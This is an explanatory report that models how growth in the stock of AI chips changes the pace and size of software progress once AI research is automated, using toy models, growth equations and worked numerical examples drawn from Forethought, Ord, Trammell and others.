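# How a growing stock of AI chips affects software progress during an intelligence explosion

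## Software progress, chip stocks and the fixed-hardware assumption

AI companies increasingly use AI systems to do AI research. If those systems took over all of the work, each improvement in AI would add to the research effort behind the next, and progress could speed up a great deal. Most mathematical models of this process assume a constant number of AI chips, so they describe only the progress that could come from better algorithms. But companies keep adding chips, which researchers use to test new algorithms as well as to train and run AI models. How would a growing chip stock affect the pace of algorithmic improvement if AI automated AI research?

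### The main terms

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) traces the idea of an *intelligence explosion* to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any human would also be better than humans at designing machines, so it could build a cleverer successor. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer definition based on the pace of progress: an AI-driven acceleration that fits years of advances into months or less. At ten times the present pace, for example, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks.

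Much of the recent modelling builds on *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 paper that Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson wrote for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. Eth and Davidson use *software* to mean everything that improves AI other than more computing hardware: algorithms, training methods, data, fine-tuning (extra training that fits a finished model to a particular role) and the tools around the model. Prompting a language model to "think step by step" is a software improvement, because it gets better reasoning out of the same chips. By contrast, the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 came mostly from more hardware, because OpenAI trained a very similar design with far more computation.

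The *hardware stock* is the total computing capacity of the AI chips available for AI development at a given time. A company with 100,000 chips can double its stock by installing another 100,000 of the same kind or by replacing all its chips with ones that are twice as fast.

*Effective compute* is hardware multiplied by software efficiency. It measures how much computation today's result would have required with older algorithms. Eth and Davidson cite an OpenAI finding that the computation needed to train an image-recognition system to a set standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. A laboratory that kept the same chips throughout would have ended the period with 44 times its initial effective compute, and one that doubled its chips would have had 88 times. More recently, the effective compute used to train AI has grown about tenfold a year, according to Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden in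 Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

*Full automation of AI research* is the point at which AI can do all the work of human AI researchers, from choosing the questions to building the next model. Forethought's papers call such systems ASARA, for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation". Davidson and Houlden imagine a company replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, so that research labour rises 900-fold. AI cannot yet do all of this work. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, but OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming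 for AI development* (2026) that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is a couple of years away, and possibly only months.

Once AI does the research, adding chips is more or less equivalent to adding researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). In one set of research tasks, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives a workforce of 20 million, and allowing for a tenfold error either way gives 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that expert-level AI needs about as much computing power to run as today's systems. Eth and Davidson warn that it may need much more. If the first such systems have to think for thousands of seconds to match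 one second of human thought, 10 million of them would do the work of only a few thousand people, at least until they needed less computing power to run.

In a *software intelligence explosion*, AI progress accelerates because AI improves software, with no need for more hardware. Whether this can happen depends on which of two rates is faster, which is easiest to see in a toy model.

### A toy model with papers and AIs

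In Eth and Davidson's toy model, all research consists of writing papers. Identical AIs each write one paper per month, and nothing makes them write faster or better. The papers' only effect is to reduce the computing power an AI needs to run. Since the hardware is fixed, doubling efficiency doubles the number of AIs that can run.

If one AI writes one paper a month and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, that doubling takes two months. There are now two AIs, but the easy ideas are gone, so the next doubling takes six papers, which they write in three months. The third takes 18 papers, which four AIs write in 4.5 months. The workforce doubles at each step while the work triples, so each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the one before, a pattern called a *fizzle*.

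If the second doubling takes three papers instead of six, two AIs can write them in 1.5 months, whereas the first doubling still takes two papers and two months. If the pattern holds, the third takes 4.5 papers and a little over a month. Ideas still get harder to find, but the number of AIs grows faster than the number of papers each doubling takes.

| Doubling of efficiency | AIs at work | Fizzle | Steady growth | Explosion |
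|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 4 papers, 2 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 8 papers, 2 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |

The ever-shorter doubling times in the last column sum to eight months, at which point efficiency in the model becomes infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes this literally. The usual view is that the curve may fit reality for a while, perhaps over a very large range of capabilities, until some limit that the model leaves out takes effect.

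### What r measures

The dividing line between the fizzle and the explosion is where each doubling of efficiency takes exactly twice as many papers as the last. Eth and Davidson express this with r, the *returns to software research*, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research labour doubles. Cumulative labour is all the work ever done in the field. In the fizzle example, suppose one paper already existed at the start. The running total of papers then goes 1, 3, 9, 27, tripling with each doubling of efficiency. Tripling is about 1.58 doublings, so r is 1/1.58, or about 0.63. In the explosion example, suppose four papers already existed. The total then goes 4, 6, 9, 13.5, growing by half each time, so r is about 1.7.

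With hardware fixed, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, and a workforce twice the size does it, so it takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long. Eth and Davidson work through two cases, both starting from a first doubling of about a month:

- If r = 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the one before: about 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days.
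- If r = 3, each takes 0.63 times as long: about 30, 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

Five doublings make a 32-fold improvement in either case. The first sequence needs 300 days for it and the second about 73.

Even the fizzle is fast at first. By a very rough estimate in the same paper, the best AI systems were improving about 64-fold a year in the mid-2020s, with software and hardware growing together. A fizzle with r at 0.7 would therefore look something like business as usual for its first year, except that it would start from AI that could already do all of AI research. The two sequences also overstate the contrast somewhat, because they assume that ten AIs get as much done in one month as one AI does in ten. If parallel researchers partly repeat each other's work, both paths move closer to steady exponential growth. Nobody knows the value of r with much confidence (Davidson and Houlden use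 a range from 0.4 to 3.6), and it must eventually fall as software nears physical limits.

Outside the toy model, it is less clear what a "doubling" of software means, because research makes AI more capable as well as more efficient. Eth and Davidson count a capability gain as a doubling if it adds as much to research output as running twice as many copies would. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this kind of measure implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from its output per unit of computing on those tasks, and finds that a software intelligence explosion needs both to improve fast enough. Ord similarly argues that a model in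 which only efficiency improves describes an explosion of labour, and is at best a lower bound on what might happen, since AI could also do research into making itself more intelligent. These seem like good reasons not to rely on a single r for forecasts. The simple model is still convenient for working out what chips do, because the hardware stock affects it only through the number of AIs at work.

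### Why analysts hold hardware fixed

The usual reason for assuming fixed hardware is that hardware changes more slowly than software. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost at once, whereas better hardware typically takes years of manufacturing and construction. Ord treats the chip stock as constant, arguing that it would grow much more slowly than self-improving software. Tadepalli gives the slightly different reason that computing hardware is unlikely to be part of the feedback loop on short timescales.

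These last two reasons differ, because hardware can lie outside the loop and still grow. Companies keep bringing online factories and data centres they planned years earlier, whether or not AI has sped up chipmaking. This growth matters more the longer the explosion takes. Suppose the stock grew fourfold a year, about as fast as the computation used in the largest training runs has grown since 2010. Over the 73 days that five doublings take when r is 3, it would grow by about a third, and ignoring that does little harm. Over the 300 days that they take when r is 0.7, it would roughly triple. The fixed-hardware approximation is therefore most accurate for very fast explosions and less accurate for slow ones and for fizzles, where extra chips would matter most.

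The other justification is that fixing hardware isolates one feedback loop. Sceptics of an intelligence explosion have often argued that chips would hold it back, since AI could not design and build better ones quickly enough. Eth and Davidson respond by assuming no new chips at all. If progress can still accelerate, slow chip production would not necessarily prevent an explosion. They also worry that rapid software progress would quickly make most proposals for governing AI out of date, because these work through hardware, for example by tracking who holds the chips or by requiring safety tests for models trained above a certain amount of computation. In Forethought's published conversation *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson and James Tillman discuss why an explosion through software alone would happen more quickly than one that depended on building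 more chip factories, and why governing it would be more difficult.

Holding hardware fixed also changes what r measures. Economists estimating returns to research in other industries often measure the input in money, which pays for laboratories and machines as well as people. Chan and colleagues count only labour, because labour is the input that multiplies in a software feedback loop. They note that this makes r lower than it would be if data and computing power were growing too. Estimates of r from the two kinds of study are therefore not interchangeable.

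Davidson and Houlden call the absence of hardware growth "obviously a conservative assumption". Their model simulates progress after full automation and estimates how many years of AI progress, at the recent pace, would fit into a single year. They put the chance of at least three years' worth at about 60%, and of at least ten years' worth at about 20%. They attribute half of recent progress to software and half to chips, so three years of AI progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software progress. The assumption is conservative in the sense that any new chips would add to the simulated total. This does not apply to the model's inputs. In particular, the estimate of r comes from years when the hardware stock was growing quickly, so it could be too high for a world of fixed hardware, and Davidson and Houlden lower it to allow for this.

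### Likelihood, speed and size

Eth and Davidson instead conclude that, because hardware will probably keep growing after full automation, an intelligence explosion may be even more likely than their analysis implies. Their conclusion is about whether progress accelerates at all. But more chips could also increase progress within a year without making acceleration more likely, as the toy model shows. If the number of chips in the fizzle example doubles once, just after the first doubling of efficiency, four AIs write the next six papers in 1.5 months instead of 3, and eight AIs write the 18 after that in 2.25 months instead of 4.5. Everything from then on takes half as long, but each doubling of efficiency still takes 50% longer than the one before, so progress still slows.

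A single purchase of chips therefore changes how fast software progresses, but not whether progress accelerates or fizzles out. Whether a continually growing stock of chips can turn a fizzle into an explosion depends on how hardware enters the growth equation and on how "explosion" is defined.

*Size*, a separate question, is how much progress there is in total before it slows for good. Davidson and Houlden guess that software could improve by another 6 to 16 factors of ten after full automation before it reached its limits. If more chips only brought software to those limits sooner, it would end up no better, though there would be more machines to run it on. But the limits may also depend on the number of chips. As Eth and Davidson note, a fixed stock of hardware can run only a finite number of distinct algorithms, which puts a ceiling on how intelligent any AI running on it could be, and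 a larger stock would raise that ceiling.

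## How additional chips speed up the search for better algorithms

In the toy model with papers, chips have a single use, which is to run AI researchers. Real laboratories also test ideas on them and train new models, so a larger stock can speed up software progress in four ways:

- Companies can run more AI researchers at once, or let each one think for longer.
- They can run more experiments, and so find out sooner which ideas work.
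- They can train larger models, which make better researchers.
- They can do research at scales that nobody has tried.

Researchers need experiments because they can rarely tell in advance whether an idea will work. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a simple division of labour in which researchers, human or AI, think of ideas and write the code to test them, and chips run the tests. Finding out which ideas work therefore requires both researchers and chips, but analysts disagree about how far having more of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

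A company with 100 times as many chips could run 100 times as many experiments of the usual size, or one experiment 100 times as large, at an untried scale. Only the large experiment would reveal a *scale-dependent algorithm*, a method whose advantage over older ones grows with the amount of computation used.

### More copies and longer thinking

Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so when a training run ends, a company can use the same chips to run many copies. In a 2025 Forethought paper, Eth and Davidson estimated that the chips needed to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. They expected the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years. For a given model, twice as many chips can run twice as many copies, and the new copies can start work as soon as the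 company installs the chips.

A company could use additional chips to give each copy of its AI more computing power instead of running more copies. "Reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, do better when they can think for longer, and the first systems to automate AI research may depend on this. The company could also do both, having some copies think at length about the most important problems while many others use less computing power on the rest.

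The capacity to run AI agents has recently grown faster than computing capacity. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series from a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimated that "agentic inference capacity" had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.8 must have come from something other than extra computing capacity, such as models that need less computation to run.

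### Larger models

More chips also allow a larger main training run, and larger models can often do things that smaller ones cannot. GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text, while GPT-3, a scaled-up version, could write working computer code and translate between languages. Such gains may help research more than any number of extra copies, because if a model cannot do some part of the work at all, a thousand copies probably cannot either.

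Larger models take more computation to run. A 2022 DeepMind paper, often called the Chinchilla paper, found that a company with more computation for training should increase the size of the model and the amount of training data by the same factor. Training computation is proportional to the product of the two, so a company with 100 times as much should train a model 10 times as large on 10 times as much data. Each copy of that model then takes 10 times as much computation to run.

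Now suppose that a company's whole hardware stock grows 100-fold and its main training run grows by the same factor. Each copy of the new model needs 10 times the computing power of an old one, so the company can run only 10 times as many copies as before. If it had kept the old model, it could have run 100 times as many. In-between choices are possible too:

| Use of a stock 100 times as large | Size of model | Computing power per copy | Number of copies |
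|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old model | 1× | 1× | 100× |
| Keep the old model, with each copy thinking ten times as much | 1× | 10× | 10× |
| Train a new model with 16 times the computation | 4× | 4× | 25× |
| Train a new model with 100 times the computation | 10× | 10× | 10× |

Suppose the available chips can run either 100 copies of an old model or 10 copies of a larger one. If parallel researchers never repeated each other's work, the larger model would be the better choice only if each copy did more than ten times as much useful research as an old one. In practice they repeat some of it, so the larger model needs a smaller advantage. If 100 copies of the old model get only four times as much done as 10 copies would, then 10 copies of the larger model would only have to do more than four times as much as 10 old ones.

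Companies' past choices suggest that they value larger models highly. Eth and Davidson compare GPT-3.5 Turbo, mostly a cheaper and faster GPT-3.5, with GPT-4, a more capable successor. Developers are generally much more excited by releases like GPT-4, and they tend to use the most powerful model they can get. This is only weak evidence about research, where a company might use a large model to choose experiments and small ones to write routine code. A company that planned to run enormous numbers of copies could also depart from the Chinchilla rule and train a smaller model on more data. This would use training compute less efficiently, but each copy would need less compute to run.

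Extra copies of the old model can start work at once, whereas a new model may take months to train, and the chips that train it cannot run AI researchers in the meantime. At recent rates, the chip stock would itself take years to grow 100-fold, or a little over three years if it grew fourfold a year. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026) that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

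### How laboratories divide their chips

A chip can do only one job at a time, so running AI researchers, testing ideas, training models and serving paying customers all compete for the same stock. Anthropic's 2026 prospectus gives unusually detailed figures on this split. Computing is the company's largest operating expense, at $5.6 billion in the second quarter (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The total for the first half of the year was $8.9 billion. Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

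Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development and $2.7 billion on running models for customers, so customers would account for about 40% of the two combined. That share seems to have fallen since, although the 2025 figures come from press reports and may not use the same categories as the prospectus.

Final training runs account for a small share of what AI companies spend on computing for research and development. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares this spending at three companies with the estimated cost of training the models they released. The final runs accounted for 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at the Chinese company MiniMax and 12.3% at its competitor Z.ai. The rest went on experiments, synthetic training data, unreleased models and other research.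 MiniMax's figure is especially uncertain because much of it depends on a rough estimate for one video model.

These are shares of spending, and the shares of computation would differ somewhat. Final training runs keep chips busy most of the time. Experiments use them less fully because chips sit idle between runs, while researchers fix bugs, and after jobs fail. AI researchers who worked around the clock might reduce this idle time and so run more experiments on the same chips.

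There is less information on how much computing power goes to AI systems that do research themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed the allocation of computing power as one of three measures for the public to follow AI development. The company estimated that AI-driven work took up about 12% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That share would presumably rise a great deal as AI took over more of the research.

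If AI research became valuable enough, a company could also move chips from serving customers to research, but only once. If two-thirds of its chips do research and one-third serve customers, moving that third to research increases the research stock by half and ends the company's revenue from customers. Some of those chips may be unavailable. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft host some of the computing power that serves OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers, and the developers may lack the control to reassign it. To keep expanding all four uses, a company needs new chips.

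### Why more researchers may not mean faster research

A company that doubles the workers, machines and land it uses to make robots can make at least twice as many, because it can build a second factory like the first. But doubling the number of research teams may not double progress, because two teams that independently discover the same algorithm achieve little more than one would. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and put the results together.

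Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, uses this to object to the usual models of an intelligence explosion. In those models, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of progress, because some effort is duplicated. But each doubling speeds up progress by the same proportion, so with enough researchers, technology could advance at any speed. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, implement and test improvements, probably several times over.

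Trammell therefore adds a quantity to the model called *parallelization technology*, which is whatever lets researchers divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results. One example would be an accurate simulator of the factory's production line, which would let engineers test many changes at once. Another is Anthropic's "agent teams", which coordinate many AI agents on one project. Useful research effort then depends on whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs (including chips) or the technology for using them in parallel.

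Researchers cannot simply run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. Trammell illustrates this with a deliberately extreme calculation. Even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. Storing them all with today's technology would require a structure so large that light could not cross it in many times the age of the universe. Researchers therefore have to choose which experiments to run, and they choose better once they know how earlier ones turned out. Individual experiments also contain steps that must happen in sequence. In a training run, for example, each adjustment to the model starts from the result of the previous one.

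Coordination is a separate constraint. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can come up with different plans, learn from each other's results and divide themselves sensibly among the promising directions. At any given time, only a limited number can do this. Raising that number is itself a research problem, so it is subject to the same limits.

What happens after full automation depends, in Trammell's model, on how quickly parallelization technology improves. The explosion example from the toy model can illustrate the three possible cases. Suppose it starts with 100 AIs instead of one, so that the first doubling of efficiency takes 200 papers, the second 300 and the third 450. The chips can run 100, then 200, then 400 AIs, but there may not be useful work for all of them. (The limits in the table are made up for illustration.)

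| Improvement in parallelization technology | AIs usefully at work | Length of each doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least as fast as the growth in research inputs | 100, 200, 400 | 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months | Explosion, as in the usual models |
| Slower than research inputs, but faster than the technology under study | 100, 175, 306 | 2, 1.7 and 1.5 months | Slower explosion |
| Only fast enough for steady exponential growth | 100, 150, 225 | 2, 2 and 2 months | Faster growth than before automation, but no explosion |

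If the pattern in the middle row continued, efficiency would become infinite after 14 months instead of 8. More chips would not bring that date forward if the company used them only to run extra copies. By the third doubling, its chips can already run 400 AIs, but only 306 have useful work to do. Twice as many chips could run 800 AIs, but the other 494 would repeat work. The company would do better to train a larger model, which would improve each researcher without adding more of them. Trammell similarly notes that automation could speed up research by making each AI more intelligent, for instance by giving it better judgement about which experiments to try, and that limits on parallel work apply only to growth in the number of AIs.

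The argument also changes how to interpret r, the returns to software research. In Trammell's model, an estimate of r above 1, meaning that software has historically improved faster than the research inputs behind it, is still necessary for progress to explode on fixed inputs, but it is no longer sufficient.

It is hard to say how soon the limit would matter. Trammell thinks a lack of researchers and equipment has usually held technology back more than difficulty in using them together. AI systems doing research may also be much easier to coordinate than humans. New copies can start with identical knowledge, without years of education or weeks of settling in, and they can share code and experimental records directly. Eth and Davidson add that an AI could draw up a research plan and then copy itself, so every member of the team would already understand it. Unlike human researchers, AI systems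 would presumably not leave to found competing companies, and some economic models suggest this would help progress considerably.

Identical copies, however, tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Today's AI teams are much less varied in their thinking than human teams of the same size, though Trammell expects further training to reverse this eventually.

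Overall, Trammell expects the switch from human to AI researchers to bring a large, one-time increase in how many can usefully work together, so extra chips could help at first. But the number of AI researchers might grow even more, to millions at OpenAI alone by Chan and colleagues' estimate, and nobody knows whether so many could find separate things to do. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. The point at which more agents stopped helping would give a first estimate of the limit, and repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how easily the limit can be raised.

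### More chips and faster chips

Some of these limits depend on whether a company adds more chips or faster ones. Doubling the number of chips and doubling their speed increase the hardware stock equally, but only faster chips reduce the time needed for steps that must be done one after another.

A research project might consist of two 30-day experiments, the second of which depends on the result of the first. With twice as many chips, a laboratory can run two such projects at once, but each still takes 60 days. With chips that are twice as fast, the laboratory can finish one project in 30 days and spend the next 30 following up on what it learned. In practice the difference is smaller, because companies can often speed up a training run by spreading each step over more chips. However, this only helps up to a point, and the steps must still run in order.

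A faster chip helps in this way only if it lets one calculation follow another sooner. A new chip may instead double its output by doing twice as many calculations at the same time, in which case it behaves much like two old ones.

The same distinction applies to thinking. A language model produces its reasoning one token after another, so a copy that thinks ten times as long at the same speed takes ten times as long to answer. Additional chips can run more such copies, but each answer still takes as long unless the model itself runs faster. Software techniques such as quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely, can also increase the number of tokens it produces per second. Eth and Davidson suggest that an AI able to do a month's thinking in a day could speed up software research significantly. They also note that physics ultimately limits such gains, since signals can travel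 only so fast within the hardware.

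## The growth equation with fixed and with growing hardware

Davidson and Houlden's model of software progress includes experiments as well as AI labour, so it accounts for new chips both running more AI researchers and testing more ideas. Letting the hardware stock grow changes one step of the algebra, and the result depends mainly on whether r is below, equal to or above 1.

### The law of motion

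Davidson and Houlden describe software progress with two equations:

rate of change of S = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

R = L^α × C^(1−α)

S is the level of software. R is the research input, which combines research labour (L) with the hardware used for experiments (C). The constant a sets the overall speed. The three exponents describe how progress responds to each ingredient. The values below match the paper's median estimates.

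| Symbol | What it describes | Value | Effect of one doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ (duplication) | How strongly the pace responds to more research effort at one time | 0.6 | Doubling R makes progress 52% faster |
| α (labour weight) | How much labour counts, as against experiments | 0.5 | Doubling L alone raises R by 41% |
| β (difficulty) | How quickly improvements get harder to find | 0.25 | Doubling S cuts the growth rate by 16%, if R stays the same |

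Dividing both sides of the first equation by S makes the factor S^(1−β) easier to understand. The left side becomes the growth rate of software, which one can think of as doublings per year, and the right side becomes a × R^λ × S^(−β). If β were zero, a given research input would produce the same percentage improvement however advanced software already was. With β above zero, that percentage shrinks as software improves.

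R multiplies labour and experiments together, so the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is 1. There would be no progress without chips for experiments, but each doubling of labour still speeds up progress by the same proportion as the last. Setting σ to 1 is a strong assumption. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a σ of about 0.83 limits the speed-up from unlimited labour on fixed hardware to roughly 30-fold.

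### Fixed hardware

After full automation, AI systems supply all the labour. If the hardware is fixed, L is proportional to S, because software that is twice as good does the work of twice as many copies on the same chips. C is constant, so the research input is proportional to S^α, and R^λ is proportional to S^(λα). Multiplying by S^(−β) gives:

growth rate of software ∝ S^(λα−β)

The exponent is λα − β. The λα term is positive because better software adds research labour, which speeds up growth, and β is subtracted because improving software uses up the easier ideas, which slows growth. Each doubling of software therefore takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if λα is greater than β, that is, if r = λα/β is above 1.

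With the values in the table, λα is 0.3 and r is 1.2, so each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last. This acceleration is much gentler than in the earlier sequences, which implicitly set λα to 1, so r alone determined the change in doubling times. With λα at 0.3, an r of 0.7 makes each doubling take 1.09 times as long as the last instead of 1.35 times, and an r of 3 makes it take 0.87 times as long instead of 0.63 times.

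Chan and colleagues use the same law without the experiment term, which amounts to setting α to 1. Their r is then simply λ/β.

### Growing hardware

Now suppose that the stock grows and the company always uses the same share of it to run AI researchers and the same share for experiments. The number of researchers depends on how good the software is and on how many chips there are to run it, so L is proportional to S × C. The research input becomes:

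R ∝ (S × C)^α × C^(1−α) = S^α × C

The growth rate of software is therefore:

growth rate of software ∝ S^(λα−β) × C^λ

This equation is this report's extension of Davidson and Houlden's model. The labour weight α drops out of the exponent on C because a company that doubles its chip stock doubles both its AI researchers and its capacity for experiments, and so doubles its research input whatever their relative importance. The exponent on S still contains α because, in this model, better software adds researchers but does not reduce the compute that each experiment needs.

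Davidson and Houlden's derivation has C^(λ(1−α)) where this equation has C^λ. Their version is correct for their purposes because they treat labour as depending on software alone. But if C grows, their formula includes the effect of additional experiments and omits the effect of additional researchers. With α at 0.5, this would halve the exponent on C from 0.6 to 0.3.

Ord does include the chips that run AI researchers. He sets labour equal to computing power times efficiency, which makes the growth rate proportional to C^λ × S^(λ−β). This is the equation above with α equal to 1, because his model has no separate term for experiments.

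Making labour proportional to S × C may understate the value of new chips, because it counts them only as a way to run more copies. A larger stock can also train a more capable model. Davidson and Houlden estimate that when training efficiency doubles, using the gain to train a model with twice the effective compute is worth about as much as doubling the number of copies twice. Doubling the training hardware would also double effective compute, so it should be worth about the same. On the other hand, the equation keeps λ at 0.6 however many researchers there are. If Trammell is right that only a limited number can usefully work in parallel, the benefit of running more copies would eventually shrink.

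We can show the effect of growing hardware by measuring research in *original-stock months*. An original-stock month is the research the company could do in a month, at any given level of software, with only its original chips. Once the stock has grown to C times its original size, each calendar month provides C^λ original-stock months. With λ = 0.6, tripling the stock makes each month count for 3^0.6, or 1.93. If the stock triples every year, the first year provides about 17 original-stock months, the first two years about 50 and the first three about 113.

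With growing hardware, software goes through the same sequence of improvements as with fixed hardware, but sooner. This makes it possible to work out what happens for every value of r.

### Three cases

The examples below assume that hardware grows exponentially at a rate g_C that AI progress does not affect. With fixed hardware and r below 1, each doubling of software takes more research time than the last. With growing hardware, each calendar month also provides more research time than the last. The growth rate of software settles where these two effects cancel. Software growing at rate g_S pulls its own growth rate down by (β−λα) × g_S, while hardware pushes it up by λ × g_C. Setting the two equal gives:

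g_S = λg_C / (β−λα)

Software progress slows down when it is faster than this rate, because it uses up easy ideas more quickly than new chips can compensate, and speeds up when it is slower. The fizzle therefore turns into steady exponential growth. The constant a does not appear in the formula, so the initial speed of progress after full automation does not affect the speed at which it settles.

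In other words, each doubling of the stock eventually leads to λ/(β−λα) doublings of software. The closer r is to 1, the larger this number becomes. With α at 0.5 and hardware tripling every year (about 1.58 doublings), the results are:

| r | Eventual software doublings per hardware doubling | Long-run software doublings a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 4.75 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 12.7 |
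| 0.9 | 18 | 28.5 |
| 0.95 | 38 | 60.2 |

If r is exactly 1, every doubling of software takes the same amount of research time. On fixed hardware this produces steady exponential growth. On growing hardware the growth rate rises in proportion to C^λ, or by 93% a year if the stock triples each year. From a starting pace of 32 doublings a year, fixed hardware would give 32 doublings every year, while tripling hardware would give about 45 in the first year, 88 in the second and 169 in the third. This growth is faster than exponential, but software remains finite at every date. Ord calls attention to this kind of growth because the usual models of an intelligence explosion leave it out.

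If r is above 1, software becomes infinite after a finite amount of research time, even on fixed hardware. Mathematicians call this point a *singularity*. A growing stock of chips provides that research time sooner, so the singularity arrives earlier. Exponential hardware growth cannot create a singularity that would not occur on fixed hardware, because it provides only a finite amount of research time before any given date.

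The exponent on S is the same with fixed and with growing hardware, so hardware growth does not change the condition for software to accelerate by itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define "self-sustaining acceleration" as acceleration that needs no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. The acceleration at r = 1 would not meet this definition, because it stops when the chip stock stops growing.

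### A worked example with r below 1

Both numerical examples use a λ of 0.6 and an α of 0.5 and start at a pace that would double software every 0.375 months, or about 11 days. This pace comes from Davidson and Houlden, who start with an Epoch AI estimate that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months. They shorten this to six months to allow for improvements made after the main training run, and then to three because a more capable model is worth more than a merely cheaper one. They guess that full automation would make software progress 8 times as fast (with a range from 2 to 32), which shortens the doubling time from three months to 0.375.

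In the version with growing hardware, the amount of hardware triples every year. This is close to actual growth, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. None of the figures accounts for a limit on how good software can become.

In the first example, β is 0.5, twice the value in Davidson and Houlden's median case. This makes r equal to 0.6, near the bottom of their range of 0.4 to 3.6.

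| Year | Software doublings, fixed hardware | Software doublings, growing hardware | Doubling time at year's end, fixed | Doubling time at year's end, growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.2 | 14.3 | 2.0 months | 1.4 months |
| Second | 4.3 | 7.1 | 3.7 months | 1.9 months |
| Third | 2.7 | 5.7 | 5.4 months | 2.2 months |
| Long run | Falls towards 0 | 4.75 | Keeps lengthening | 2.5 months |

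In the first year, new chips add only about two doublings to the 12 that software would go through with fixed hardware, because most of that year's progress happens in the early months, when the stock has hardly grown. In the third year, software doubles more than twice as many times as it would with fixed hardware. By the end of that year, software is about eight doublings ahead, which makes it roughly 240 times as good, and there are 27 times as many chips to run it on.

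Progress slows down in both versions. With growing hardware, the pace would fall over several years from 32 doublings a year towards 4.75, slowing less each year. If r were between about 0.91 and 1, with the same starting pace, hardware tripling every year would instead speed progress up from the start, until it levelled off at a higher rate.

Davidson and Houlden put the pace of progress before full automation at one doubling every three months, or four a year. Progress falls below that pace after about 19 months on fixed hardware, but on growing hardware it stays above it and eventually settles only slightly higher. In this example, automating all AI research makes progress very fast for the first year or two. After that, progress is not much faster than before automation, and sustaining even that speed requires the stock of chips to keep growing.

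### A worked example with r above 1

Setting β to 0.25 gives Davidson and Houlden's median r of 1.2. With fixed hardware, the singularity comes after 0.375 ÷ (0.693 × 0.05), or about 10.8 months, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2 and 0.05 is λα−β. With hardware tripling every year, it comes after about 8.5 months, when the company has done as much research as its original stock of chips would support in 10.8 months. After six months, software has doubled 23 times on fixed hardware and 31 times on growing hardware.

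The stock does not even reach 2.2 times its original size by the time of the singularity. This is why the date moves by only a little over two months. How much it moves depends heavily on how fast progress starts, as one can see by using the whole range for the initial speed-up:

| Initial speed-up from full automation | Singularity, fixed hardware | Singularity, growing hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 43.3 months | 22.2 months |
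| 8 times | 10.8 months | 8.5 months |
| 32 times | 2.7 months | 2.5 months |

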